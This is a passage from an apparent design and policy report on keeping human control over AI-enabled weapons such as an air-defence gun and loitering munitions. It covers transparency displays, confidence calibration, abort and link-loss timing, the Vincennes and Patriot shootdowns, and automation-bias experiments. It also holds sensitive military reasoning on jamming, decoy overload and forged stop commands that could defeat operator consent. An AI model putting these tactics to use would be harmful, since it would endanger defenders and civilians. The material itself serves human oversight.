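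### Awareness, error detection, workload and speed

Bhaskara's review for Australia's defence science organisation, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, examines situation awareness, performance, response time and workload as separate outcomes. Buyers should also assess them separately, because a display can improve one and worsen another.

The evidence on situation awareness is encouraging. For *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret the display of an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on situation awareness and task performance in this setting.

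In the thesis's systematic review of 17 controlled experiments, transparency tended to help. According to the review, results were promising when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. The effects varied with the task, the kind of agent and how well designers had built the information into the main display. The favourable conclusion covers an operator who is supervising by vetoing shots during a raid, but it doesn't extend to most of a quiet night, when the same operator is only watching.

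More transparent displays improve overall accuracy more reliably than they improve error detection. Suppose software gives 100 recommendations, 75 of them right. With an old display, people accept 60 of the right ones and reject 15 of the 25 wrong ones, so they decide correctly 75 times. With a new display, they accept 70 of the right ones and still reject 15 of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rises from 75 to 85 per cent, but they catch no more errors. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reviews two earlier studies with similar results. People told right advice from wrong better with a more transparent display, but more of the gain came from accepting good advice than from rejecting bad advice. For the gun, the project has to count the wrongly classified friendly drones that operators save and report that number separately from overall accuracy.

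Workload mostly stayed the same. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in subjective or objective measures, and van de Merwe's thesis reports no effect on mental workload. Wright and colleagues found no significant difference in questionnaire scores, eye movements or pupil size, although they had complete eye data for only 36 of the 60 participants. In the 2024 experiment, the students reported lower workload with the fuller display, probably because it worked some things out for them.

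Decisions were also no slower in most of these experiments. Response times did not rise in the study by Mercado and colleagues, and the students in the 2024 experiment decided faster. However, Mercado and colleagues note that earlier research had found better performance along with more workload and longer response times. The convoy experiment provides little evidence about speed under pressure, because the simulation paused while participants decided. A real drone will keep moving while operators decide, so the gun's project team has to time its own operators.

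### How added detail can do harm

More detail can make wrong advice more convincing. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also reviews a 2021 study in which greater transparency led people to reject less of the wrong advice and made them worse at telling it from the right advice. A reason can persuade people who haven't checked it. To someone operating the gun, "small, low, no identification signal" sounds like a good reason to fire, but the friendly drone fits that description too.

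Transparency may help even less when the software is reliable. In a related 2023 experiment, it helped people reject wrong advice in trials where they had been told the software was less reliable, but not in trials where they had been told it was highly reliable. The researchers suspected that participants had not looked closely at the extra information when they expected the advice to be right. The experiments with uncrewed vehicles and convoys used software that was wrong in a quarter to three eighths of cases. If the gun's software is wrong about five objects in 100, its operators will have much less reason to read the evidence, and the gains seen in those experiments may shrink or disappear.

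Operators also have too much to read. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a paper for a NATO meeting, Chiou and Lee argue that better information alone cannot secure control. People who face many options and a lot of data tire of deciding, and may leave both the work and the sense of responsibility to the machine. Chiou and Lee would like systems to respond to the person as well, for example by pointing out an important signal that the person has missed. Their criteria for this are still preliminary. The gun could sound an alert if the operator has not acknowledged a match with a friendly flight plan within five seconds, though this would help only if such alerts were rare.

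### What a confidence figure means

If a classifier marks many objects "hostile, 90 per cent", about 90 in 100 of them should be hostile. Engineers call such a score calibrated, and they can check it by grouping logged objects by score and counting how many in each group were hostile. Suppose that only 70 in 100 of the objects marked 90 per cent were hostile, while the 80 per cent mark was accurate. An operator with time to check only one of two objects would check the one marked 80 and let the gun fire at the one marked 90, even though the second is less likely to be hostile.

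A figure that was calibrated in trials can also become wrong when the traffic changes. A classifier might put a red "hostile" symbol on 90 per cent of attackers and 5 per cent of friendly drones. In a raid with 95 attackers and five friendly drones, it would mark on average 85.5 attackers and 0.25 friendly drones, so more than 99 per cent of the marked objects would be hostile. On a quiet night with five attackers and 95 friendly drones, it would mark on average 4.5 attackers and 4.75 friendly drones, so slightly less than half of the marked objects would be hostile. The display should either adjust the figure for the expected traffic or warn the operator that it applies only during a raid.

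People also misread accurate figures. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in accuracy from 95 to 99 per cent looks slight, although it cuts errors from five in 100 to one in 100. After reviewing research on uncertainty, they favour ranges and graphics over bare percentages, but note that graphics did not always help. In one study of air traffic control, colours and symbols showing the uncertainty in an aircraft's speed and heading worked better than a single probability, but adding the aircraft's projected path did not make people significantly more accurate.

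One of their recommendations does not suit a veto. They advise military designers to present outcomes as chances of success, because people handle information about losses badly and tend to take greater risks to avoid a certain loss. But the operator has a veto because the software is wrong in a few cases, and "95 in 100 objects like this were attackers" draws attention away from those cases. The display could add "5 were friendly", which gives the same information and shows the operator what to look for.

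Experiments have given mixed results on whether confidence information helps. In the 2024 study, 67 of the students also saw each recommendation labelled "somewhat confident" or "highly confident", and the other 64 did not. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy, workload or speed. Students who saw "somewhat confident" rejected more of the wrong advice, but also rejected more of the right advice and took longer. The study describes a similar pattern among pilots using a system that advised them about ice on the aircraft. An updated confidence display made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but many said they always rejected low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct.

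A gun operator with that habit would stop every shot marked "somewhat confident" and let attackers through. A label that only signals doubt encourages this habit. A display is more useful if it shows the source of the doubt and what would resolve it, for example "camera view blocked; clear view expected in 6 seconds".

Users may dislike seeing uncertainty even when it helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of another interface for uncrewed vehicles, found that usability appeared to fall when the interface showed uncertainty, while performance rose. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding uncertainty did not increase trust further. Neither result is a reason to leave uncertainty out, since an operator may be right to trust the weapon a little less.

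### Objects the software has never met

A confidence figure is least meaningful when an object is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Many classifiers divide 100 per cent among the classes they were built to recognise. If those are "attack drone", "friendly drone" and "bird", a weather balloon will still be labelled as one of them. The software might mark it "attack drone, 97 per cent" because it looks even less like a bird or a friendly drone. The 97 per cent only compares the three classes, so it does not show that none of them is correct.

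Engineers can add a separate check that measures how far an object's data lie from the training data. If the distance is large, the display should replace the percentage with "unfamiliar object" and show the facts that do not depend on the classifier: size, speed, height, direction and the camera picture. The gun should then wait for the operator's approval, even if it would normally fire unless someone stopped it. Chiou and Lee similarly want systems to show their limits when those limits matter, because a warning in the terms of use does not help the person who is deciding.

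The check can fail. A friendly drone with a broken transmitter may look entirely familiar, because its shape and speed match thousands of training examples and only its signal is missing. The project can test the check by keeping some types of object out of the training data and counting how many of those objects the check marks as unfamiliar. If the check also marks too many ordinary objects, such as seagulls, operators will soon stop paying attention to it.

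### USS *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly, and the recorded data showed a climbing aircraft sending a civilian identification code. Crew members nevertheless told the captain that an F-14 fighter was descending and speeding up towards the ship. He had less than four minutes between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

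The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. It attributed the false reports mainly to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data. After someone identified the aircraft as an F-14, others read the later information to fit. The investigation also found a probable source for the military identification code that the crew had linked to the airliner. The equipment accepted replies from a set area, and an operator had left that area over the airport at Bandar Abbas, where the flight had taken off. The equipment may therefore have picked up a military aircraft on the ground there.

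The displays made these mistakes easier. The large screens in front of the captain showed where the aircraft was but not its height. A small separate readout showed the height as a number but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare successive numbers during a battle. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the report but asked for more work on the displays. He wanted crucial data to stand out so that a captain and his main assistants would not have to keep shifting their attention between screens.

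In terms of the transparency model, *Vincennes* had the data for level 1, but the crew had to work out in their heads what the data meant and what would happen next. An arrow marked "climbing" on the main screen, where everyone could see it, would have contradicted the belief that a fighter was diving. It might not have been enough, since people who expect an attack can misread an arrow too. The gun's display can still avoid both known problems with little effort by showing whether each object is climbing or descending and flagging any identification reply that comes from somewhere other than the object's position.

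### Design choices and signs of failure

The designers should make their choices in roughly the order below, because later choices depend on earlier ones. For example, a well-calibrated confidence figure is little help to an operator who can't see the flight plans. The signs of failure are suggestions for the hypothetical gun, and an observer could find each of them in a trial or a log.

| Order | Design choice | Sign that it has failed |
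|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put the facts that could overturn a classification on the main screen | Operators open other screens or pick up the telephone before they can decide |
| 2 | Show the mode, the next target and the seconds until the gun fires | Operators cannot name the next target, or are surprised by a shot |
| 3 | Show results and trends, such as "climbing" or "28 seconds left", in place of raw numbers | Operators do sums during a raid, or two of them disagree about what an object is doing |
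| 4 | Put evidence against the classification next to the evidence for it | Operators can repeat the software's reason but accept as many planted errors as they did without it |
| 5 | Show how often the software was right about similar objects, and where the present doubt comes from | Logged results do not match the figures, or operators stop every shot that has a low figure |
| 6 | Mark unfamiliar objects, remove their percentage and require approval | Types of object left out of training receive ordinary high scores, or the mark appears so often that operators ignore it |
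| 7 | Remove details that change no decision, and move long explanations to the debriefing | After a new detail is added, operators take longer or accept more wrong classifications, even if they like the display better |

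## Building the means to stop, redirect and correct the system

A display that matches object 14 with a friendly flight plan is useful only if the operator can spare object 14. The gun in the opening case had a single stop button, and pressing it would have let the attackers through as well. Puscas describes the interface as the way people intervene when other forms of control falter, for example because the plan no longer fits events on the ground. An operator may want to refuse one target, while a commander may want to suspend all automatic fire, so designers have to provide a separate control for each. The times in the table are illustrative.

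| Intervention | Who may do it | Time until it takes effect | Radio link | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one target | The operator | 3 seconds | Not if a cable connects the cabin to the gun | The gun stays active and ignores that object |
| Abort a weapon in flight | Whoever controls that weapon | 4 seconds | Yes | The weapon is still in the air with a live warhead |
| Narrow the limits | The commander | 10 seconds for a prepared limit, minutes for a new one | Only for weapons in flight or at a distance | Automatic fire continues within the smaller limits |
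| Suspend automatic fire | The operator, the commander or anyone beside the gun | 3 seconds | Not with a switch on the gun | The sensors and screen stay on; people can still fire by hand |
| Correct the data or the model | Engineers prepare it, the commander approves it | Minutes for a missing flight plan, weeks for the classifier | No, but every copy needs the update | The system behaves differently from the one the operators know |

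### Refusing one target

Suppose an operator marks object 14, a friendly drone, "do not fire", and the gun moves on to another object. Making that refusal last is difficult because the radar software, which links successive detections into a track, may lose the drone behind a hangar and pick it up again as object 19. If the refusal applied only to the number 14, the gun could fire at the drone unless the operator noticed and refused again.

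The software could carry the refusal over to any new track that begins where the old one should have continued. But the refusal might then transfer to an attacker flying close behind the friendly drone. When two objects come that close, the gun should hold fire on both and prompt the operator to identify the friendly one.

The operator should also be able to choose the next target. If two friendly drones are in the air, a gun that selects targets automatically may turn from one to the other.

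### The last useful moment to abort

The gun's operator cannot stop a shot once it is fired, but the operator of a loitering munition may still be able to stop an attack after launch. Loitering munitions are expendable drones that circle over an area, find a target, fly into it and explode. The base might use one against the truck that launches the enemy's drones. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 types. Manufacturers say most loitering munitions need a person's approval to strike and many have a "wave-off", which lets the operator break off an attack if, for example, civilians enter the area.

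According to the product page for AeroVironment's *Switchblade 600*, an American munition for use against armoured vehicles and people, operators can abort an attack at any time and then attack the same target or another one. The data sheet for AeroVironment's *Switchblade 300 Block 20 Precision Loitering Munition* lists a similar feature for a smaller weapon that one person operates from a tablet. An abort order sent in the last few seconds will not change where the munition explodes, though the operator may well still be able to send it.

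Suppose a munition flies at 60 metres per second, the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, the link takes 0.5 seconds to carry the order, and the munition takes 2 seconds to steer away. It covers 60 × (1.5 + 0.5 + 2) = 240 metres before it is clear of the target. The operator can therefore prevent the strike only by reacting to something that is visible while the munition is at least 240 metres away. If the target is a truck and a child steps out from behind it when the munition is 200 metres away, the operator may see the child and order the munition to steer away, but it will still hit the truck.

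The real distance is often longer. If the video also reaches the operator half a second late, the distance grows to 270 metres. The 1.5-second figure applies only if the operator already knows what would justify an abort. If the operator needs another five seconds to work out whether the people beside the truck are soldiers, the distance is 540 metres even without the video delay.

People and vehicles also keep moving during the four seconds. A pedestrian at 1.5 metres per second covers 6 metres, and a car at 15 metres per second covers 60. At the last moment when intervening can still work, the operator therefore has to watch a wider area than the warhead would hit.

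The camera has to show enough detail at that distance. One that is 1,280 pixels wide with a 20-degree field of view covers a width of about 85 metres at 240 metres, so a person half a metre wide fills about eight pixels. The project would have to test whether operators using a tablet outdoors can recognise a civilian from an image that small. If they can do so reliably only at 150 metres, the munition must either approach at no more than 37.5 metres per second (150 metres ÷ 4 seconds) or carry a better camera. Flying more slowly makes the munition easier to shoot down.

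After an operator aborts an attack, the munition is still in the air, and the operator must find another lawful target or a safe place to bring it down. Bode and Watts give an endurance of 15 minutes to six hours for the anti-personnel and anti-armour types in their catalogue. If a munition with 15 minutes' endurance breaks off after 13 minutes, its operator has two minutes to do this. This time pressure makes a hasty second attack more likely, so the crew should choose the safe place before launch. Approval to strike one target shouldn't carry over to another.

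The person who launches a munition may not be the person who can abort it. SMG Conferences' *MQ-9A Reaper Successfully Launches Switchblade 600 Loitering Munition for the First Time* reports a demonstration in which an operator in the Reaper's ground station handed control to someone closer to the operational area. Launched from an altitude of about 9,100 metres, the munition could travel over 175 kilometres. At an illustrative speed of 60 metres per second, that flight would take almost 49 minutes, long enough for the original reason for the attack to go out of date. The new operator therefore needs to know that reason as well as have the controls. During the handover, both people should be able to abort, but only one should be able to order an attack.

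### Narrowing the limits or suspending fire

A commander who learns that a friendly unit will fly a drone north of the runway can close that part of the gun's sector. Drawing a new boundary on a map may take minutes, so it helps to prepare likely restrictions, such as "nothing north of the runway", that take effect with one command. The new limit must also apply to objects that the gun has already selected. Otherwise the gun may still fire at a friendly drone that it selected ten seconds before the change.

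Bode and Watts want states to control how long loitering munitions can operate and over what area. Reducing the distance a munition can travel from its launch point from 50 kilometres to 5 shrinks the area it can strike from about 7,850 square kilometres to about 79. But a commander can narrow the limits of a munition in flight only while the communications link works. If the link fails, the munition keeps its existing limits, which is a reason to set tight limits at launch and widen them later if necessary.

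Suspending automatic fire is a blunter measure, for when people no longer trust the classifier or do not understand what the gun is doing. It should stop the firing but leave the radar and screen running, because the operator needs them to decide what to do next. Many people should be allowed to suspend fire, so that a soldier who sees the barrel following a helicopter can press the switch without asking permission. Only a few should be allowed to resume automatic fire, and the commander should find out what went wrong first. The base also needs another defence in the meantime, or the commander will be reluctant to suspend automatic fire.

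### When the operator is silent or the link fails

A weapon needs a default for the times when no order arrives. The table compares four for a loitering munition.

| Default | What the munition does | Military cost | Risk to civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Circles without attacking | The target may escape, and the battery runs down | Low at first, but the munition has to come down eventually |
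| Return | Flies to a recovery point | The attack fails, and the enemy may follow the munition to its crew | A live warhead passes over people along the route |
| Self-deactivate | Makes the warhead safe and comes down | The crew loses the munition, and the enemy may recover it | The wreck may hit someone, or the warhead may still be live |
| Continue | Completes the attack or keeps searching | Lowest, if the target is still the right one | Nobody can stop the attack if civilians appear |

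Holding only postpones the decision, so the designers must pair it with a later action, such as returning after three minutes without contact. To return, the munition must navigate while the enemy may be jamming satellite signals as well as the link, and some munitions cannot land safely.

Like the jammed drones described earlier, a munition set to "continue" when it loses its link may finish the attack its operator chose or pick a new target. Bode and Watts found that some munitions in service appear to have a latent ability to find and strike targets without a person, and that public sources contain too little information to judge the precise quality of human control. A buyer therefore has to ask the manufacturer whether losing the link can activate that ability, and check the answer by cutting the link in a trial.

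Suppose that in 1,000 attacks on targets chosen by operators, jamming cuts the link 300 times while there is still time to abort. If operators would have aborted one attack in 20 because civilians appeared, "continue" would complete 285 attacks they would have allowed and 15 they would have aborted. "Hold" would prevent all 300. In a town where operators would abort one attack in four, "continue" would wrongly complete 75. A commander might accept "continue" over open sea and forbid it in the town. The urban case matters because manufacturers advertise 18 of the 24 munitions in Bode and Watts's catalogue for urban use.

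A preset response to a lost link cannot help if the link fails too close to impact. The munition might wait two seconds to distinguish a lost link from a brief interruption, then take two more to steer away. At 60 metres per second, it would need at least 240 metres to do both. If contact returns after a longer break, the munition should wait for a new order before attacking, because the operator has not seen what changed during the break.

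An operator's silence is harder to interpret than a broken link. Under veto control, silence may mean that the operator has checked the object and agrees with the shot, or that the operator is unconscious. On a quiet night, the gun could prompt the operator to press a key every few minutes and pass control to the air-defence centre if the operator does not respond. During a raid, the operator could press one key to say "checked, no objection". Requiring that key press before firing would turn veto control into approval control.

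### Correcting more than the single case

After the gun shoots down the friendly drone, the crew should first save the evidence. The record should include the sensor data, the software version, the limits in force, the operator's inputs and what the screen showed, all time-stamped. Investigators can then compare what the operator saw with the list of what the operator needed to know. The crew should record near misses in the same way. If operators veto five wrong shots in a month and nobody records them, the classifier will appear to have made no errors that month.

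The commander can restrict the gun before anyone knows the cause, for example by requiring approval before it fires on small, slow objects approaching from the direction friendly drones use. The restriction somewhat slows the response to attackers from that side, but it protects the next friendly drone that same night.

Other units with the same software need a warning just as quickly. Suppose 40 guns use the same classifier, and each meets a friendly drone with a broken transmitter once in 50 nights on average. Across the force, that makes between five and six encounters a week, so a report that takes a week to pass through the chain of command would come too late to protect those drones. The first warning can simply give the software version, the kind of object and the restriction to apply. Secrecy can delay even that, particularly between allies, so allies should agree beforehand what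 such a warning may contain.

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit that 49 stakeholders from different disciplines helped create, recommends constant feedback between the people involved at different stages of a system's life. This feedback is needed because engineers know which changes are possible, while operators know which errors occur in use. The purchase contract should therefore give the military the right to read and share the system's logs, and require the supplier to respond to reported errors by a deadline.

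The engineers then have to find the cause, which may lie outside the model. If the flight plan never reached the gun, retraining the classifier would not fix the fault. If the classifier treated a missing signal as strong evidence of hostility, engineers could reduce the weight it gives to the signal's absence, but it might then label some attackers without a signal as unknown. The retest must therefore cover both the friendly drones that the gun misidentified and the attackers that it used to identify correctly, with enough of each to give reliable results. The commander lifts the restriction only after the new version passes, and operators learn what has changed before they use it.

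A person should check each operator's veto before it enters the training data. If the gun learned directly from vetoes, an operator who wrongly vetoed fire on several attackers would teach the classifier to ignore them, and an enemy could produce the same effect with drones designed to look friendly. The AutoPractices Project calls its final stage "review, reuse, and/or retire", and retirement should be a real option. For example, the gun's project team could decide in advance that two wrong shots with the same cause after a supposed fix will end automatic fire until the gun has a different classifier.

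### Confusion, partial stops and blame

Operators can have every control they need and still be wrong about which mode the system is in. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how this contributed to one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. A battery detected what looked like an incoming missile but was probably a false radar track. To prepare, an officer ordered the crew to bring the launchers from standby to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered a shot. The missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18.

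A gun that comes out of standby should start in approval mode and need a separate, deliberate command to fire automatically. The confirmation for "resume" should also state the consequence in words, such as "gun will fire at two objects now".

A stop order may reach only part of a system. An operator could halt one gun while its radar tracks continue to feed a second gun, which then fires at the same friendly drone. If four munitions are in flight and each has a 95 per cent chance of receiving an abort in time, the chance that all four receive it is about 81 per cent (0.95⁴), provided the failures are independent. The screen should distinguish "stop sent" from "stop confirmed" for each weapon, so the operator can see which one is still attacking. A stop switch on a gun should cut the firing circuit directly, because a stop command that depends on the gun's main software may fail when that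 software does.

Some operators will hesitate to use a control even if it works perfectly. An operator might veto a shot because an object seems to match a flight plan, but the object could be an attacker that goes on to destroy the fuel store. The log would then show that the machine was right and the operator overruled it. If the investigation punished the operator, the rest of the unit would learn that letting the gun fire is safer for them. The operator in the opening case risked blame for failing to intervene, so operators could be blamed for either choice.

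Commanders can reduce this fear by judging an intervention on what the operator could see and how many seconds they had. They also need to look at the operator's whole record. Suppose an operator vetoes ten shots, two at friendly drones and eight at attackers. The eight mistaken vetoes may be acceptable if the gun had time to engage the attackers later, but not if attackers regularly reached the base. Even then, the remedy may be to show better flight plans on the screen. Bode and Watts observe that advertisements show loitering-munition operators in calm, orderly surroundings, whereas soldiers who carry such weapons in a backpack will use them under the stress and danger of the front line. An investigator who replays the log in a quiet office can easily overlook those conditions too.

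### Enemies who exploit the need for consent

Any point at which a weapon waits for a person's consent gives the enemy something to attack. The Atlantic Council, working with the office of NATO's chief scientist, has studied how adversaries might counter AI-enabled capabilities and what this means for the alliance. Jamming the link is the simplest way to stop a person from giving consent. An enemy that learns every munition turns back when it loses its link can protect a truck as well with a cheap jammer as with armour.

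An enemy can also overload the operator with decoys. At the 28 seconds per object in the time budget, checking ten decoys would take 280 seconds, but a real attacker among them leaves only 50. The enemy can also imitate whatever triggers extra caution, for instance by building a drone that looks on radar like an aircraft with people on board. Bode and Watts cite the argument that forces facing autonomous weapons do best amid clutter, which could draw more of the fighting into towns. Clutter also makes it harder for operators to judge a target, and fighting in towns endangers civilians whether or not a person has to approve the attack.

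These tactics support the military argument for letting weapons act alone, but removing the operator gives the enemy other opportunities. Ten decoys that would have kept an operator busy could instead make an automatic gun use up its ammunition. An enemy who knows what the classifier treats as a target could lure the gun into shooting near an airliner, to cause a disaster that the base's side would be held responsible for. It is therefore useful to compare the losses the base would suffer under each arrangement against an enemy who understands it. Exercises can measure those losses if one team plays that enemy.

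Armed forces can keep the requirement for operator consent and still make it harder for an enemy to exploit. A second link on another frequency makes jamming more difficult. If the display groups similar decoys and shows any object that differs, operators can handle the group with one decision. Setting limits in advance for very fast objects leaves operators free to judge slower ones. Armed forces can also keep their defaults secret from the enemy, although operators must know them.

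The stop command needs protection, because an enemy who can forge it can switch off the base's defences. Checking that an order is genuine takes time, and every half second adds 30 metres to the distance at which an operator must abort the munition. A cable and a guarded switch largely avoid that problem for the gun. A munition in flight has to accept orders by radio, so its designers need to include the time for the security check in the link delay when they calculate the last moment an operator can abort.

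## Why people miss or approve machine errors, and what helps

An operator with a clear display and a working way to refuse a target may still let the gun fire at a friendly drone. People stop checking a system that is nearly always right, and they lose track of events when they only watch. Once a machine has labelled an object, they also tend to interpret other evidence in light of that label. Psychologists have studied these effects for about 40 years, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms. The effects matter just as much for an officer at a desk who approves a list of targets.

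### Attention drifts from a reliable system

On the first night, the gun's operator checks every red symbol against the flight plans. After two hundred symbols, the operator has found nothing wrong. There is also a radio to answer and a log to fill in, so the operator starts to check every second symbol, and then only the odd-looking ones. Each reduction is reasonable, because the time goes to work that visibly needs doing. But when a friendly drone with a broken transmitter appears as a red symbol, it doesn't look odd, so the operator doesn't check it.

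Researchers call this complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence of how it affects performance. Forty people took part in two flight-simulation experiments, in four half-hour sessions each. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched the gauges for malfunctions, and they had to step in when the routine missed one. The routine's reliability stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability caught about 33 per cent of its failures, compared with about 82 per cent in the other group.

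When participants had only the gauges to watch, they noticed failures very well, whether the routine's reliability varied or stayed constant. Competition from other tasks was therefore a large part of the problem. A base that cuts a position by having the gun's operator also handle radio traffic may lose the human checks it relies on.

Even a dedicated observer can miss more over time if the task is hard. In a driving simulator, people looked out for hazards that a partly automated car might miss. They detected fewer as the 40-minute drive went on, and they reported stress and a high workload. Other results are less clear. An early experiment with simulated air traffic control did not find the expected drop in alertness when a computer helped people detect conflicts between aircraft. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi,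 2025) describes the findings on partly automated driving as mixed.

Rare errors are also harder to find. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools, much as baggage screeners search for weapons. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. If the gun's operators behaved the same way and a new classifier cut its errors from 1,000 to 100 in every 10,000 objects, the number of errors the operators miss would fall from 160 to 30. That is about a fivefold reduction, even though the classifier's errors fell tenfold.

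### Watching erodes awareness

People who only monitor a system lose awareness of the situation and are slower and worse at taking over, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. Someone who aims a gun by hand at a flying object has to keep track of where it is, how high it is flying and where it will be in a few seconds. If the gun aims itself, the operator sees the same symbols but no longer has to put them together. When the gun then picks the wrong target, the operator has to piece the situation together before making any decision, and may have lost some of the skill needed to take over.

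Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it in 1995. Participants chose routes in a car-navigation task with the help of an expert system, an older kind of AI that follows written rules. Their share of the decision ranged from all of it to none, and then the system failed. People with low situation awareness then took longer to decide, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Participants under full automation still perceived the basic facts but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. In the gun's time budget, this loss would therefore mainly affect the 15 seconds for understanding and barely affect the three seconds for noticing a symbol.

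The problem is worse when people assume that no warning means nothing is wrong. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, give the example of a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed at Detroit in 1987, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the wings correctly for take-off. They relied on a warning system to alert them to such a mistake, but it had failed.

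Air-defence crews have worked under these conditions for decades. Bode (2025) notes in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that 89 states operate air-defence systems, and that designers have been automating the crews' tasks since the 1960s. In the French Crotale, for example, software selects the sensor and the operator has a limited time to override it. Bode finds that automation has made the operator's role both smaller and more complicated. Operators have little useful to do for long stretches, then have a couple of seconds to judge the output of a system they may not fully understand.

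### Why more automation helps until it fails

Designers might respond by automating less, or by automating different parts of the job. Kaber and Endsley tested ten ways of dividing the work. Thirty students had to eliminate coloured boxes moving towards the centre of a screen, and there were always too many to eliminate them all. The computer could help monitor the boxes, draw up a plan, choose a plan or carry it out. In some trials, the automation stopped at random moments and the student did the whole task manually for a minute. In others, the screen froze while the student answered questions about what had been on it.

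Students dealt with the most boxes when the computer only helped carry out their own plans, and with fewer when it also took part in the planning. But students who worked entirely by hand let the most boxes through, so removing the automation doesn't solve the problem either.

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had compared different degrees of automation. While the automation worked, more of it went with better performance (an average rank correlation of 0.51). In the nine experiments that also measured how people coped after it failed, more automation went with worse performance (a correlation of −0.34). The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further.

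The trade-off was sharpest when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was 0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown, though the second figure rests on very few studies. For the gun, this is the change from a screen that gathers the evidence about each object to one that recommends which object to shoot. An operator who still has to choose the target has a reason to understand the objects on the screen.

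The evidence on awareness is weaker. Of the 11 experiments that measured it, five found that more automation reduced it, four found no effect and two found an improvement. One of those two was reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber themselves. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, and the analysis ranked results by statistical significance, which ignores how large the effects were. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Their objection is a good reason not to use the correlations to predict how well people will perform with a particular gun, but a weaker reason to ignore the direction of the result, which fits the accounts of air-defence accidents.

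### A recommendation changes how people read the evidence

Suppose a classifier labels an object as hostile mainly because the object sends no identification signal. The operator sees the label, looks for confirmation, and finds that the object sends no signal. This seems to confirm the label, but the operator has counted the same fact twice.

The effect can be large. Suppose an object is as likely to be friendly as hostile, and a missing signal is four times as common among hostile objects as among friendly ones. The missing signal raises the odds that the object is hostile to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. An operator who treats the red symbol and the missing signal as separate evidence arrives at 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. The operator may also discount evidence against the label. A match with a friendly flight plan would have prompted a phone call if seen first, but after the red symbol it may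 look like a coincidence.

Automation bias can make people do the wrong thing because a machine recommended it, or do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) measured both kinds of error among students in a simulated flight task. Students with an automated aid responded correctly to 59 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while students without the aid responded correctly to 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students took it about 65 per cent of the time, even though other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted the recommendation.

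Professional experience reduces the bias but does not remove it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. An image analyst who checks a machine's proposed target does similar work. But the analyst may never find out who was in a targeted building, while a radiologist usually learns eventually whether the patient was ill.

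### Experiments on security and lethal force

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from a human or an AI, and could then change their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to follow it wrongly, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty also mattered, as did whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent. A short briefing that tells a crew how good an AI-enabled weapon is could therefore make them more likely to follow its errors. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so it is unknown whether trained crews would show the same pattern.

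In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, who might die if the participants chose wrongly in a simulated drone mission. Participants then saw a rapid series of images marked with friendly or enemy symbols, judged whether a target was friend or enemy, heard a robot's opinion and decided whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random, but participants reversed their first judgement in most cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. The images were brief and ambiguous by design, so participants had good reason to be unsure, as does an operator who glimpses an object through cloud.

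Experiments with military professionals are much scarcer. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested pilots in a simulated attack. In one condition, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. In another, the computer did everything. Pilots who made the final decision responded faster on a separate monitoring task. This result supports leaving people a meaningful part of the task, but it doesn't show that these pilots would have caught a misidentified target.

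### The arithmetic of target review

The gun's operator judges objects one at a time, but a decision-support system can give an officer a long list of proposed targets. A headquarters may describe the officer's review of that list as its safeguard, but it may never have measured the numbers that determine how effective the review is.

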